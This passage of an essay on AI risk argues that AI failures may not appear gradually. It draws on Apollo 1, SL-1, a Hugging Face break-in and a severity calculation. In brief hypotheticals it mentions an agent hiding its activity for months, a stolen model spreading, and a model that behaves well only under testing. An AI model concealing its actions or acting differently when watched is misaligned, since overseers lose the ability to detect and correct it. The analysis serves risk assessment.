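These accidents do not refute the view that AI failures will appear gradually, because many of them had smaller precursors, such as the oxygen fires before Apollo 1 and the sticking control rods at SL-1. People saw these warnings but misread them or did too little about them, which is a serious objection to the claim that institutions correct failures in time.

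A more modest conclusion is that the view has to count laboratories, as well as the world outside them, as places where failures can appear. People can then learn from small failures during training and testing, provided that monitoring and incident reporting start before release. *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) lends this conclusion some support. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the break-in exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy. Kapoor and Narayanan have come close to this position themselves. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how companies organise safety work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues added that institutions need serious reform and called resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence.

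This revision seems right, but it makes the view harder to disprove, because almost any accident short of a disaster can now count as an early warning. The continuity hypothesis suggests that evidence against it would include an agent that competently hid its activity for months, or a first public incident that had already done serious harm.

The view may also hold for most harms but fail for the largest. Suppose that 9,999 failures out of 10,000 each do one unit of damage, and the last does 100,000. Someone who expected every failure to be small would be right 99.99 percent of the time but would miss about 91 percent of the damage. It therefore helps to grade failures by severity, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) does for loss of control.

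None of the earlier test accidents caused harm on a global scale, so they cannot show that AI will, but they do show why people may not be able to correct a failure gradually. The harm may be complete before anyone can react, it may spread by itself, or it may come from conditions the tests did not include. A stolen AI model could spread, and a model that behaves well only when tested could pass every check.

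Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the doubt. The description is fair, but measuring an asteroid does not make it more likely to hit the Earth. AI researchers get some of their best evidence about dangerous models by building and testing them, and some of these tests themselves caused harm in 2026.
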